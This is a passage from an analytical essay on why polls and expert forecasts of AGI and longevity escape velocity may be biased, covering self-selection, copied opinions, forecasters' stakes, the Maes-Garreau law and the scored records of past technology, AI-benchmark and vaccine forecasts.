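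Published predictions are also biased toward early dates, because people who expect early dates have more reason to publish them. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who write books about the year 2050 and expect AI in ten different decades. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the others may not, so anyone who collects predictions from the books may find only the early ones.

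A poll that asks everyone the same question includes forecasts that would rarely be quoted. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon published a forecast that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. Eight years later Donald Michie, another early AI researcher, polled 63 people working in or around the field. According to *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, only 17 of them expected adult-level AI within 20 years, and 26 expected it to take more than 50. One poll is weak evidence, but it suggests that the most quotable forecasts of the time were not typical.

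### Who answers

Self-selection is the bias that arises when the people who choose to answer differ in opinion from those who do not. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error it causes:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

The error is the average answer in the poll minus the average opinion in the whole population. Here f is the share of the population who answer, σ is the standard deviation of opinion, and ρ is the correlation between opinion and answering, where answering counts as 1 and not answering as 0.

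The formula follows from simple algebra. The average among those who answer differs from the population average by the covariance between answering and opinion, divided by f. That covariance equals ρ × σ × √(f(1 − f)), because √(f(1 − f)) is the standard deviation of a variable that is 1 for the share f who answer and 0 for the rest. Dividing by f gives Meng's result, which holds for any poll in which people report their opinions truthfully, whatever made them answer.

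In the longevity society, f is 500/20,000, or 2.5%, so the square root is 6.2. If the correlation between optimism and answering is 0.1, the poll's average is off by 0.62 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 30 years, the average date would be 19 years too early.

Meng also calculates the effective sample size, the number of independent, randomly chosen answers that would be as informative as the answers in hand. In a large population it is approximately f/(1 − f) divided by ρ². For the society, that is 0.0256/0.01, so the 500 answers are as informative as about three random ones.

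A correlation of 0.1 does this much damage even though it sounds small. For example, suppose that exactly half of the 20,000 members are optimists, who expect LEV by 2050, and the other half are sceptics, who don't.

| Correlation | Optimists' response rate, compared with sceptics' | Optimists among the 500 who answer | Equivalent number of random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.1 times | 53% | 256 |
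| 0.05 | 1.9 times | 66% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 4.3 times | 81% | 3 |

In the last row, 406 optimists and 94 sceptics reply. Meng hoped correlations this high would never arise in practice, but his main example was an election poll. If people answer a poll mainly because the subject excites them, a fourfold difference in response rates is easy to believe.

The usual margin of error doesn't measure bias in who replies. A pollster who treated the 500 replies as a random sample would report that 81% of members were optimists, give or take three points, when the truth was 50%. More replies of the same kind would shrink the margin and make the pollster more confident in the wrong figure. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

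Meng estimated from a large survey that the correlation between supporting Donald Trump in the 2016 presidential election and reporting that choice was about −0.005, which means Trump's supporters were very slightly less likely than others to report their choice. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be only about as accurate as answers from 400 randomly chosen voters.

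Valerie Bradley and colleagues found a similar problem in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (2021). In May 2021, a survey that recruited people through Facebook and collected about 250,000 answers a week overstated the share of American adults who had received a first dose by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 answers per round overstated it by 14 points. A carefully recruited panel run by Axios and Ipsos, with about 1,000 answers a week, gave reliable figures. Bradley and colleagues calculated that a survey of 250,000 people can produce an estimate no more accurate than one from a random sample of ten.

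By Meng's formula, answers from half of any large population are worth at most 400 random answers if the correlation is 0.05. *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a blog post about that study, describes the intuition that leads people to trust large samples anyway. A survey that reached 99% of a population would be nearly perfect even if it were somewhat biased, so people expect that getting closer to 99% must help a great deal.

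Researchers could measure these errors because officials had counted the votes and the vaccine doses. Poll answers alone don't reveal the correlation between responding and holding a particular view, because they come only from people who responded. No official count exists of what longevity enthusiasts or ageing researchers believe, so a pollster has to guess the correlation or contact the people who didn't respond.

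### Opinions copied from shared sources

Even a perfectly random sample is worth less than its size if people make the same mistakes. Suppose that each pair of forecasters has errors with a correlation of r. The average of their n forecasts is then only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasts. With r = 0.3, 100 people count as 100/30.7, or about three. Polling a million people would hardly help, because the result can never exceed 1/r, which is 3.3. If r were only 0.05, the 100 people would count as 17.

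Copying is an obvious cause of correlated errors. If a thousand people heard the same talk and adopted the speaker's date, their answers add almost nothing to the speaker's own. Their agreement also narrows the range of answers, which an outsider can easily mistake for confidence based on evidence.

The formula applies to shared errors, but agreement alone doesn't prove that people share an error. Astronomers agree on the date of the next eclipse because they can all calculate it correctly, as their long record of accurate predictions shows. Nobody who forecasts AGI or LEV has such a record, so a close cluster of dates for either could come from shared knowledge or a shared mistake.

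### A stake in the answer

Advocates who need donations have a reason to name a date near enough to excite donors. The cell biologist Judith Campisi, who advised de Grey's SENS Research Foundation, said de Grey had "two hats", one of them for raising funds. She was talking about his claim that someone alive today will live to 1,000, which she said he didn't really believe, and not about his date for longevity escape velocity (LEV). A reader quoted her interview in a comment on *Reporting on the Longevity Leaders Conference*, a post on Fight Aging!, a website that campaigns for rejuvenation research.

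A forecaster's stake in the answer makes the forecast less informative, but it does not make the forecast false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance of LEV by 2045 and then hears an advocate say that it will happen. If the advocate would be 90% likely to say so when LEV was coming by then and 80% likely when it was not, the listener's estimate should rise only to 22%. If the speaker were instead a longstanding sceptic, who would be 40% likely to say so when LEV was coming by then and 10% likely when it was not, the estimate should rise to 50%.

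People who profit from the way things are now also have a stake in these forecasts. In Fight Aging!'s *The Actuarial Press Interviews Aubrey de Grey*, de Grey tells actuaries that the people who pay them don't want to know the truth about longer lives. Pension providers would face huge costs if their customers lived decades longer than planned.

### The AI-safety leaders' survey

In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival, answered a survey about AGI. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the job roles in the 2025 economy, whether or not employers used it. The organisers described the attendees as leaders and key thinkers. Among the 59 who agreed to make their answers public, the median answer for the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of existing was 2033, and the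 middle half of answers ran from 2031 to 2036.

The 2,778 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence. Part of the 14-year gap comes from the definitions, since automating 90% of roles is easier than automating every task. Another part may come from AI progress in the two years between the surveys. The rest presumably reflects who answered. Someone who expects AGI in 2100 has little reason to make AI safety a career, and critics of the poll said that people who work on AI's present harms seldom attend such meetings.

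One critic also thought that the organisers had invited people with similar views, given them influential memos to read and then presented their answers as a consensus. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before they read the memos. The critic was mainly concerned about views on funding priorities, but the attendees could also have copied their dates from one another. If the errors in their dates had a correlation of 0.3, the 59 answers would be about as informative as three independent ones.

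The attendees are unlikely to have chosen early dates out of hope that they would live to benefit, because the median attendee gave a 25% chance that humanity will die out or permanently lose power before 2100. But they still have a stake in early dates, which make their work more urgent and easier to fund.

The larger survey had a 15% response rate, so it is also vulnerable to self-selection. If optimism and responding were correlated at 0.1, its 2,778 responses would be about as informative as 18 random ones. Its main advantage is that Grace and colleagues chose a definite population and could check whether some groups responded more than others. Nobody has a list of all AI-safety leaders, so we can't calculate what share of them answered the 2026 survey.

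### A pensions survey and a prediction market

The Biogerontology Research Foundation, a British charity concerned with ageing research, surveyed a very different group. *Longevity expectations in the pension fund, insurance, and employee benefits industries* (Zhavoronkov, 2015) reports that the charity sent a questionnaire to 1,200 members of an international association for employee benefits and received 102 replies, 100 of them usable. On average, the respondents expected to die at 87, and they thought that women then aged 40 would retire at about 68. Of those who answered a question about news of medical discoveries, 70% said such news would affect their expectations only weakly.

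Zhavoronkov thought this attitude was shortsighted, and de Grey helped with the manuscript. The charity's hopes can't explain the result, because the answers went against them. Self-selection is also unlikely to overturn it. The response rate was 8.5%, and the expected ages of death had a standard deviation of ten years. By Meng's formula, even a correlation of 0.1 between responding and expected age of death would have shifted the average by only about three years. We can therefore be fairly confident that most members expected to live to an ordinary age.

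That tells us little about when LEV will arrive, because pension experts know about past death rates but not necessarily about the biology of ageing. Taking a survey can also change people's opinions. A fifth of respondents said this one had affected their beliefs about their own life expectancy.

Prediction markets seem to avoid these problems, since traders with poor judgement lose money to better ones. The Foresight Institute promotes research on longevity and other ambitious technologies. A play-money market opened for its 2023 Vision Weekends, *Will one person currently alive reach longevity escape velocity?*, gave a probability of 48%. Its creator warned that the criteria were vague because the aim was to start a discussion. One user argued that AGI would probably lead to a cure for ageing within ten years, so the question was mainly whether humanity would survive AGI. The bets of traders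 who agreed would have reflected their views on AI safety more than on medicine.

Traders also had almost no reason to correct the price. The question can be settled as "no" only after everyone now alive has died, perhaps around 2145. Someone certain of "no" could buy it at 52 and receive 100 about 120 years later, a return of half a per cent a year. Until then, traders can profit only by guessing how other traders' opinions will change, so the 48% is closer to a poll of interested people than to a tested forecast.

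### Have de Grey's and Kurzweil's dates moved?

If a forecaster keeps to the same arrival date, the predicted wait should shorten by one year each year. Critics of longevity escape velocity (LEV) suspect that its advocates keep predicting the same wait. Comparing statements that de Grey and Kurzweil made in different years can test this suspicion.

| Forecaster | Date of statement | Forecast | Implied date |
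|---|---|---|---|
| De Grey | 2006 | 50% chance of first-generation therapies within about 25 years | 2031 |
| De Grey | April 2016 | 50% chance of LEV in 20 to 25 years | 2036–2041 |
| De Grey | February 2019 | LEV in 18 years, revised from 20 | 2037 |
| De Grey | April 2019 | About a 50% chance of LEV by around 2035 | 2035 |
| Kurzweil | 2016 | LEV around 2029 | 2029 |
| Kurzweil | 2026 | LEV around 2032 | 2032 |

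The April 2019 forecast comes from Fight Aging!'s *Aubrey de Grey on the Dawn of the Era of Human Rejuvenation*. Kurzweil gave his earlier date in an interview with *Playboy*, and Ynetnews reports the later one. De Grey's 2006 forecast was about therapies, but a Fight Aging! reader quoted a 2012 statement in which he said LEV would probably arrive around the same time as a treatment that gives 60-year-olds another 30 healthy years, so the rows are roughly comparable.

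De Grey's predicted wait for longevity escape velocity (LEV) shortened by at most five years between 2006 and 2016, and possibly not at all. It then fell to 16 years by April 2019. Over those 13 years, his predicted date slipped by about four years. The critics are right that the date slipped, but the predicted wait did not stay at 25 years. Kurzweil's predicted date slipped by three years in ten.

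In early 2019, de Grey changed his forecast from 20 years to 18, which put the date at 2037. A 20-year forecast made in 2017 would have given the same date, and it was already within the range he gave in 2016. The change still attracted attention as a sign of new optimism. He based it on evidence that different kinds of damage affect one another more than he had thought, so repairing one kind might help with others.

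De Grey's supporters point out that his forecasts always depended on money. According to a Fight Aging! writer, the plan originally assumed about $100 million a year. The SENS Research Foundation received about $7 million in 2017, mostly in a few large donations of cryptocurrency. Since the assumed funding didn't arrive, the slip in his dates doesn't prove that he misjudged the science. But anyone who uses those dates has to estimate separately when the money will come. A reader of the site objected that other people's discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, had advanced the plan at no cost to his foundation, so the old budget was a poor measure of progress.

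De Grey's median also doesn't show how uncertain he was. In 2016 he gave at least a 10% chance that LEV would take more than 100 years, because researchers might run into unforeseen problems. With a constant hazard rate, a 50% chance of LEV within 20 to 25 years would imply only about a 5% chance of it taking more than a century.

### The Maes-Garreau law

Kurzweil was 68 when he predicted that longevity escape velocity (LEV) would arrive in 2029, and American men of that age could expect to live until about 2032. He was 78 when he predicted 2032, and could expect to live until about 2035. Both dates were about three years before his own likely death.

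Kevin Kelly, a founder of *Wired* magazine, used the name "Maes-Garreau law" for people's tendency to predict that a welcome technology will arrive at the latest date they could live to see. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, the computer scientist Pattie Maes collected public predictions that people would one day copy their minds into computers, and compared the predicted dates with the years in which the forecasters would turn 70. Reportedly they matched in every case, but nobody kept the data.

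Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on 55 predictions of human-level AI for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, compared with the 17% expected if the dates were spread evenly over the 60 years around that point. If the law held strictly, older forecasters would also predict much shorter waits, but AI Impacts found a correlation of only −0.017 between age and predicted wait in a later version of the data.

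Armstrong and Sotala found instead that 34 of the 95 predictions put AI between 16 and 25 years away. Grace's correction changes how these predictions divide between experts and non-experts, but not the total. A date 20 years ahead is close enough to attract attention and far enough away that the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check it. Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. This is a reason to be wary of any forecast that puts a milestone about 20 years ahead.

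These tests don't settle whether the law holds for LEV. As AI Impacts points out, wishful thinking should be stronger when the technology could save the forecaster's own life, and human-level AI would not do that directly. Kurzweil fits the law well. De Grey fits it loosely, since his 2016 range ended about four years before a British man of his age could expect to die. But both are famous advocates, and people who expect LEV after their deaths have less reason to campaign for it. A fair test would need the ages and predicted dates of a few hundred people who forecast LEV, including people journalists never quote.

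### The case for listening to enthusiasts

Enthusiasts may know more than other people. In the early 2000s most AI researchers had lost interest in neural networks, and those who still worked on them did so largely because they believed in them. They were right, although a critic could have dismissed their optimism as self-selection. When people join a field because they noticed something others missed, self-selection makes the group better informed.

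AI researchers' record on nearer milestones partly supports this defence. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found that their survey forecasts were too early for six milestones and too late for six, usually by a small margin. If optimists had dominated the surveys, most of the errors should have been too early. In a 2022 tournament, AI specialists also predicted results on several AI benchmarks more accurately than superforecasters did. Enthusiasts for LEV have no comparable record, because no widely surveyed date for a milestone on the way to LEV has passed yet.

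People with a motive for making a claim can still be right, and excluding them would exclude nearly everyone who has studied longevity escape velocity (LEV) closely. De Grey's argument that a first therapy would give researchers time to develop a second deserves to be judged on its merits, whoever makes it. Readers can check an argument without trusting the person who makes it, but they have to trust the forecaster when a date comes without reasons. A count of how many enthusiasts agree therefore deserves much less weight than their arguments.

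### Making such a poll more useful

A poll of enthusiasts shows what they believe, which helps predict what they will fund and campaign for. It can also suggest how early a plausible forecast can be. If people who lean towards early dates expect longevity escape velocity in 2060, an outsider should be skeptical of a forecast of 2040. Repeating the poll with the same people would show whether new evidence is changing their minds.

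The first improvement is to define the population before asking anyone, for example as everyone who has published in any of ten named journals on ageing since 2023. Unlike "people interested in longevity", that group can be listed, so pollsters can calculate the response rate and find out who didn't respond.

Pollsters can also follow up a random sample of the people who didn't reply. In the longevity society, 81% of the 500 volunteers were optimists, compared with 49% of the 19,500 members who didn't reply. If the pollsters choose 100 of those silent members at random and persuade all of them to answer, they will find about 49 optimists, give or take ten. Weighting the two groups by size gives 0.025 × 81% + 0.975 × 49%, or 50%, which is the true figure. The pollsters learn far more from these 100 answers than from the 500 volunteers. In practice some people will still refuse, but each one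 who agrees reduces the possible error.

Experts' written reasons help readers detect copying. In the first three surveys reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and together wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation. If 40 of them cite the same essay, a reader can treat their answers as closer to one opinion than to 40.

Pollsters should also include questions that will be settled within a few years, such as whether a named drug will pass its next trial. Armstrong and Sotala note that experts judge best when they get quick feedback, which forecasters of AGI and LEV almost never get. Scores on these questions can show which forecasters always predict events too early.

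Bets give people a reason to state what they really believe. In 2000 the biologist Steven Austad said that the first person to reach 150 was probably already alive, and S. Jay Olshansky disagreed. Fight Aging!'s *The Long Term Wager on Living to 150* describes the bet that followed. Each put $150 into a fund, and Austad wins if anyone born before 2001 reaches 150 by 2150 with a sound mind. The president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science will choose three scientists to judge the result. In 2016 each added another $150. Austad cited drugs that lengthen animals' lives. Olshansky expected a major breakthrough in his lifetime but thought it would come too late for people born before 2001.

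The bet between Austad and Olshansky has a much clearer test than the Foresight market, and the fund could exceed $200 million by 2150 if it keeps growing at 9.5% a year. But neither man expects to live long enough to learn who won, and because they staked equal amounts, we can infer only that Austad thought the chance was above 50% and Olshansky thought it was below. Smaller bets, at stated odds, on trials that will finish within five years would reveal more about what each man believes and show them sooner where they were wrong.

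## How accurate long-range forecasts have been

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI or LEV, but researchers have scored more than a thousand old forecasts of other technologies. Their results can be used to compare the accuracy of trends, base rates and expert opinion, and to test the sceptics' view that a forecast date more than about ten years away carries little information.

The best-known sceptic of long-range forecasting is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose forecasting tournaments identified the first superforecasters. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, quotes his claim that, apart from lucky hits, there is no evidence that political or economic forecasters "can predict anything ten years out beyond the excruciatingly obvious". Anyone predicting the year a new medicine will arrive has to be roughly right about the science, funding, regulators and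 competition, all of which have more time to change the further ahead the forecast looks.

Tetlock's own data are a less direct test of this claim than people often assume. He asked experts for forecasts up to 25 years ahead, but only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when he published his results in 2005, so his "long-term" scores mostly concern events three to five years away. Muehlhauser found that accuracy fell over that range, but by less than he had expected. In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues returned to the longer forecasts and found that specialists had done better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not changes to national borders.

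Some quantities are easy to forecast decades ahead. A 1980 report predicted that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000, which was only about 4% too high. A commenter on *How feasible is long-range forecasting?* objects that the general question makes little sense, because long-range forecasting is trivially feasible for some subjects and trivially infeasible for others. The useful evidence for AGI and LEV is how well people have predicted new technologies.

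### Technology forecasts after their deadlines

The Tauri Group, a consultancy that worked for the US Defense Department, collected forecasts from old reports and checked whether the events had happened. It verified 310 forecasts in its first project and 1,055 in an extension, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues published the main findings in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013).

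*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports success rates of 38–39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones. A forecast counted as successful if the event came early or late by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003.

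Even a forecaster who knew the exact odds would not score highly under this rule. Suppose an event has a constant hazard rate and the forecaster names its true median date. The chance that it happens between 70% and 130% of the way to that date is 2^(−0.7) − 2^(−1.3), or 21%, whatever the horizon. The forecasts up to ten years ahead scored almost twice that, so the forecasters knew something about timing. The longer forecasts did worse, which supports the sceptics. But under this rule, an event that came eight years late on a 20-year forecast counts the same as one that never happened.

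Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts from numerical methods had the most accurate timing, while events predicted by experts were the most likely to happen eventually. Forecasts with the wrong date were too early as often as they were too late. On this evidence, an expert panel's opinion on whether AGI will arrive this century deserves more trust than its median estimate of the year.

In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to judge the list. Muehlhauser (2016) explains in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that the experts rated each item from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), and that an average of 2 or lower counted as accurate. About 45% of the items met that standard.

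Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts about computing and communication were correct, compared with half or fewer in each of the other eight fields, which included health and biotechnology. The judges gave some of their best ratings to widespread business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright suggests that computing was easier to predict because its costs were already falling steadily in 1967. Kahn and Wiener had no comparable trend for hibernation.

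Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the forecasts. They listed another 25 "less likely" innovations, and would have accepted odds of five to one on some of them, which implies a probability of 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they must have given each of the first 100 a higher chance than that. They would therefore have expected more than 83 to come true, but only about 45 did.

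### Why the military forecasts scored so well

Kott and Perconti took 81 statements about land warfare in 2020 from five sets of sources published in the 1990s, one of which was an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged their accuracy, each in their own fields, and could give partial credit. The average score was 0.76. Statements about sensing, cyber warfare and command averaged 0.87, while statements about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

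| Study | Years ahead | Condition for success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Up to 10 | The event came within 30% of the horizon, early or late | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 or more | Same | 14% |
| Albright, computing and communication | 33 | Judges agreed that it had happened by 2000 | About 80% |
| Albright, each other field | 33 | Same | 50% or less |
| Kott and Perconti, information | 20 or more | A working system existed by 2020, with partial credit | 87% |
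| Kott and Perconti, physical | 20 or more | Same | 65% |

Much of the difference between 14% and 76% probably comes from how the forecasts were scored. Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that armies would have a certain drone by 2020, and it went into service in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success because the drone arrived before the deadline, but Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because their rule required the drone to appear between 2013 and 2027.

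Kott and Perconti also judged forecasts leniently, accepting a tested prototype anywhere in the world even if no army had adopted it. They argue that armies often put off buying a weapon until they need it, which has little to do with the technology. But their score therefore measures accuracy about the laboratory and testing stages, not about use. Planners may also have had an easier task than other forecasters, since armies tend to fund what their planners expect.

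The list includes forecasts that contradict each other. One says that a laser on an aircraft will be able to destroy another aircraft, and another says that laser weapons will not be available on ground or air platforms. A good average score would not have helped a reader in 1999 choose between them. Kott and Perconti also did not count the important technologies that all the sources had missed, which they acknowledge as a serious limitation.

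They cite a smaller study with a cleaner test, in which a 1981 panel considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. By 2011, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved correct. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so this is modest evidence that experts can predict better than chance 30 years ahead. The panel only had to say whether each development would happen, which is also the kind of prediction at which Fye and colleagues found experts to be strongest.

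### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) used precisely worded questions, collected numerical forecasts and rewarded accuracy, so its results are easier to interpret. The 2022 tournament had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

In the tournament described in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online, superforecasters with other superforecasters and specialists with other specialists. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, and the merged groups debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

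By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had given low probabilities to what happened in AI.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
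| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Superforecasters and specialists both overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. For machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, the median forecast for 2024 was 320,000 tonnes a year among superforecasters and 600,000 among specialists, but the actual figure was about 10,000.

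The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in all of these cases, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their greater accuracy on AI may therefore be due as much to general optimism as to a better understanding of AI.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions that had resolved. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. This also limits what the result shows about AGI. Predicting no change must have worked badly for the AI benchmarks, whose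 scores rose faster than most participants expected.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's forecast. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change algorithm, but none that it beat trend extrapolation.

Jing Meng, Rupert Way and colleagues compared expert forecasts with trend-based forecasts more directly in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2021. They collected experts' past forecasts of the costs of six energy technologies, then used Moore's law and Wright's law to make their own forecasts from past data. They checked both sets against actual costs in 2019. The models' median forecasts were closer overall, and their ranges contained the true cost much more often. The models' ranges may have done better because Farmer and Lafond's error formula widens them as the forecast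 horizon grows, while experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Both the experts and the models underestimated progress in nearly all the technologies.

### AI forecasts one year ahead

As in the XPT, people underestimated AI in a contest that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organised between 2021 and 2023, according to Sarma and colleagues. Scores on benchmarks such as MATH came out near the top of the forecasters' ranges or above them. The professional forecasters he hired were the least accurate and were still too low in the second year, while machine-learning researchers had improved by then. Steinhardt's own predictions and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead claims that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did, so accounts disagree about which group to trust.

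A later survey produced smaller errors. Epoch AI analysed 421 people's forecasts of AI progress to the end of 2025. The respondents were self-selected, and most came through a newsletter and posts on X. Most were early in their careers, and the group leaned towards early dates, with half expecting high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

| Measure | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
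|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
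| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks very accurate, but it combined early forecasts that tended to be too low with later ones that tended to be too high. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards, as people slightly overcorrected in response to the release.

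The revenue forecast was the least accurate, and here extending a trend did not help. Many respondents expected revenue to double or treble in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but even trebling the correct one, $6.4 billion, would have produced only $19.2 billion.

Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The answer fell within these ranges about 87% of the time for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. They were therefore cautious enough about some familiar benchmarks but overconfident about AI's effect on business, for which they had less data.

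Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later. Two people can agree on next year's scores and still disagree about how relevant those scores are to HLMI. Similarly, XPT participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks to humanity.

Forecasters seem to have underestimated AI again in 2026, since Cotra and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts both made forecasts of METR's time horizon that look too low.

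### Vaccines and cancer trials

When American officials announced in April 1984 that scientists had found the virus that causes AIDS, Margaret Heckler, the health secretary, said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Trials in American volunteers began in 1987, about a year later than she had hoped. But many people took her to mean that a vaccine would be available in two years, and 42 years later no regulator has licensed one. The virus mutates quickly and hides in the body's cells, and almost nobody clears an infection naturally, so vaccine designers have had no successful immune response to copy.

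Forecasts of a COVID-19 vaccine were too pessimistic. In May 2020, US government adviser Anthony Fauci was cautiously optimistic about a vaccine within one or two years, according to a timeline in *COVID-19 vaccine perceptions in the initial phases of US vaccine roll-out*. *A review of COVID-19 vaccines in development* (2020) gives experts' estimate as 12 to 18 months if regulators hurried. In an international survey that year, *Physicians’ Perspectives on COVID-19*, 23% of physicians thought there would never be a useful vaccine, and 44% thought it would take at least 12 months. American regulators had authorised the first one by 11 December 2020, 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, according to *An analysis of the waning effect of COVID-19 vaccinations*.

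In late June 2020, Patrick Kane and colleagues asked 28 vaccine experts for more precise dates, and reported the answers in *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines*. According to a follow-up, *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines*, the experts gave a best estimate, a soonest date and a latest date for three milestones: results from a trial with at least 5,000 participants, a vaccine for the people at highest risk, and a vaccine for the general public.

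On average, the experts thought that the general public in the United States and Canada would have a vaccine by September or October 2021, and by June at the earliest. Every American adult was eligible by 19 April 2021. The experts' best estimate looked 15 months ahead and was about five months too late, and even their earliest date was too late. They also gave a roughly 40% chance that the first large trial would fail to show that its vaccine worked, but the trial succeeded.

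Still, the experts did far better than a base rate would have. New vaccines had typically taken about ten years to develop, and the fastest, for mumps, had taken four. The experts knew that governments were paying for factories before trial results came in, that companies were running trial phases in parallel, and that a pandemic would quickly expose volunteers to the virus. They shortened the usual ten years by almost the right amount. A base rate is a poor guide when effort suddenly increases this much, but to improve on it, forecasters have to notice the increase and judge its size.

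Cancer specialists have shown less skill in a more ordinary setting. *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?* (2021), by Daniel Benjamin and colleagues, reports how well 137 oncologists predicted the results of randomised trials in their own specialties. It measures their accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

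The oncologists averaged 0.29, slightly worse than always answering 50%. Their average forecast was 34%, close to the true success rate of 40%, but they could hardly tell which trials would succeed. Averaging their forecasts improved the score to 0.25 but didn't help distinguish successes from failures.

Researchers are more hopeful about their own trials. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, surveyed 740 people leading trials and found them too optimistic about whether their trial would meet its main goal, recruit enough patients and finish on time. Only 17% of those asked replied, so the figures may not represent all investigators. The two studies suggest that, for treatments against ageing, outside specialists may estimate the success rate of a group of drugs reasonably well,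 but a developer's predicted date for its own drug is probably too early.

### Do errors run in opposite directions?

The XPT results suggest that forecasters underestimate progress in software and overestimate it in physical technology. If this were a reliable rule, a reader could move AGI dates earlier and LEV dates later. Some older evidence fits. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, argues that someone who extended the 1966 trends in materials, transport and pharmacology would have expected far more progress than occurred, and would have underestimated progress only in electronics.

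But there are many exceptions on both sides. RAND's automation panel predicted a date decades too early for a machine to pass an IQ test, and Herbert Simon's prediction that machines would do all human work was also too early. Solar panels and most of the other energy technologies that Jing Meng and colleagues studied are physical, yet their costs fell faster than experts expected. COVID-19 vaccines also arrived earlier than expected. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* says that most technology forecasts are too optimistic, but it gives mobile telephony, which needed a great deal of physical equipment, as an example of a success that surprised even some of its inventors. In the much larger sample that Fye and colleagues analysed, early and late errors were equally common.

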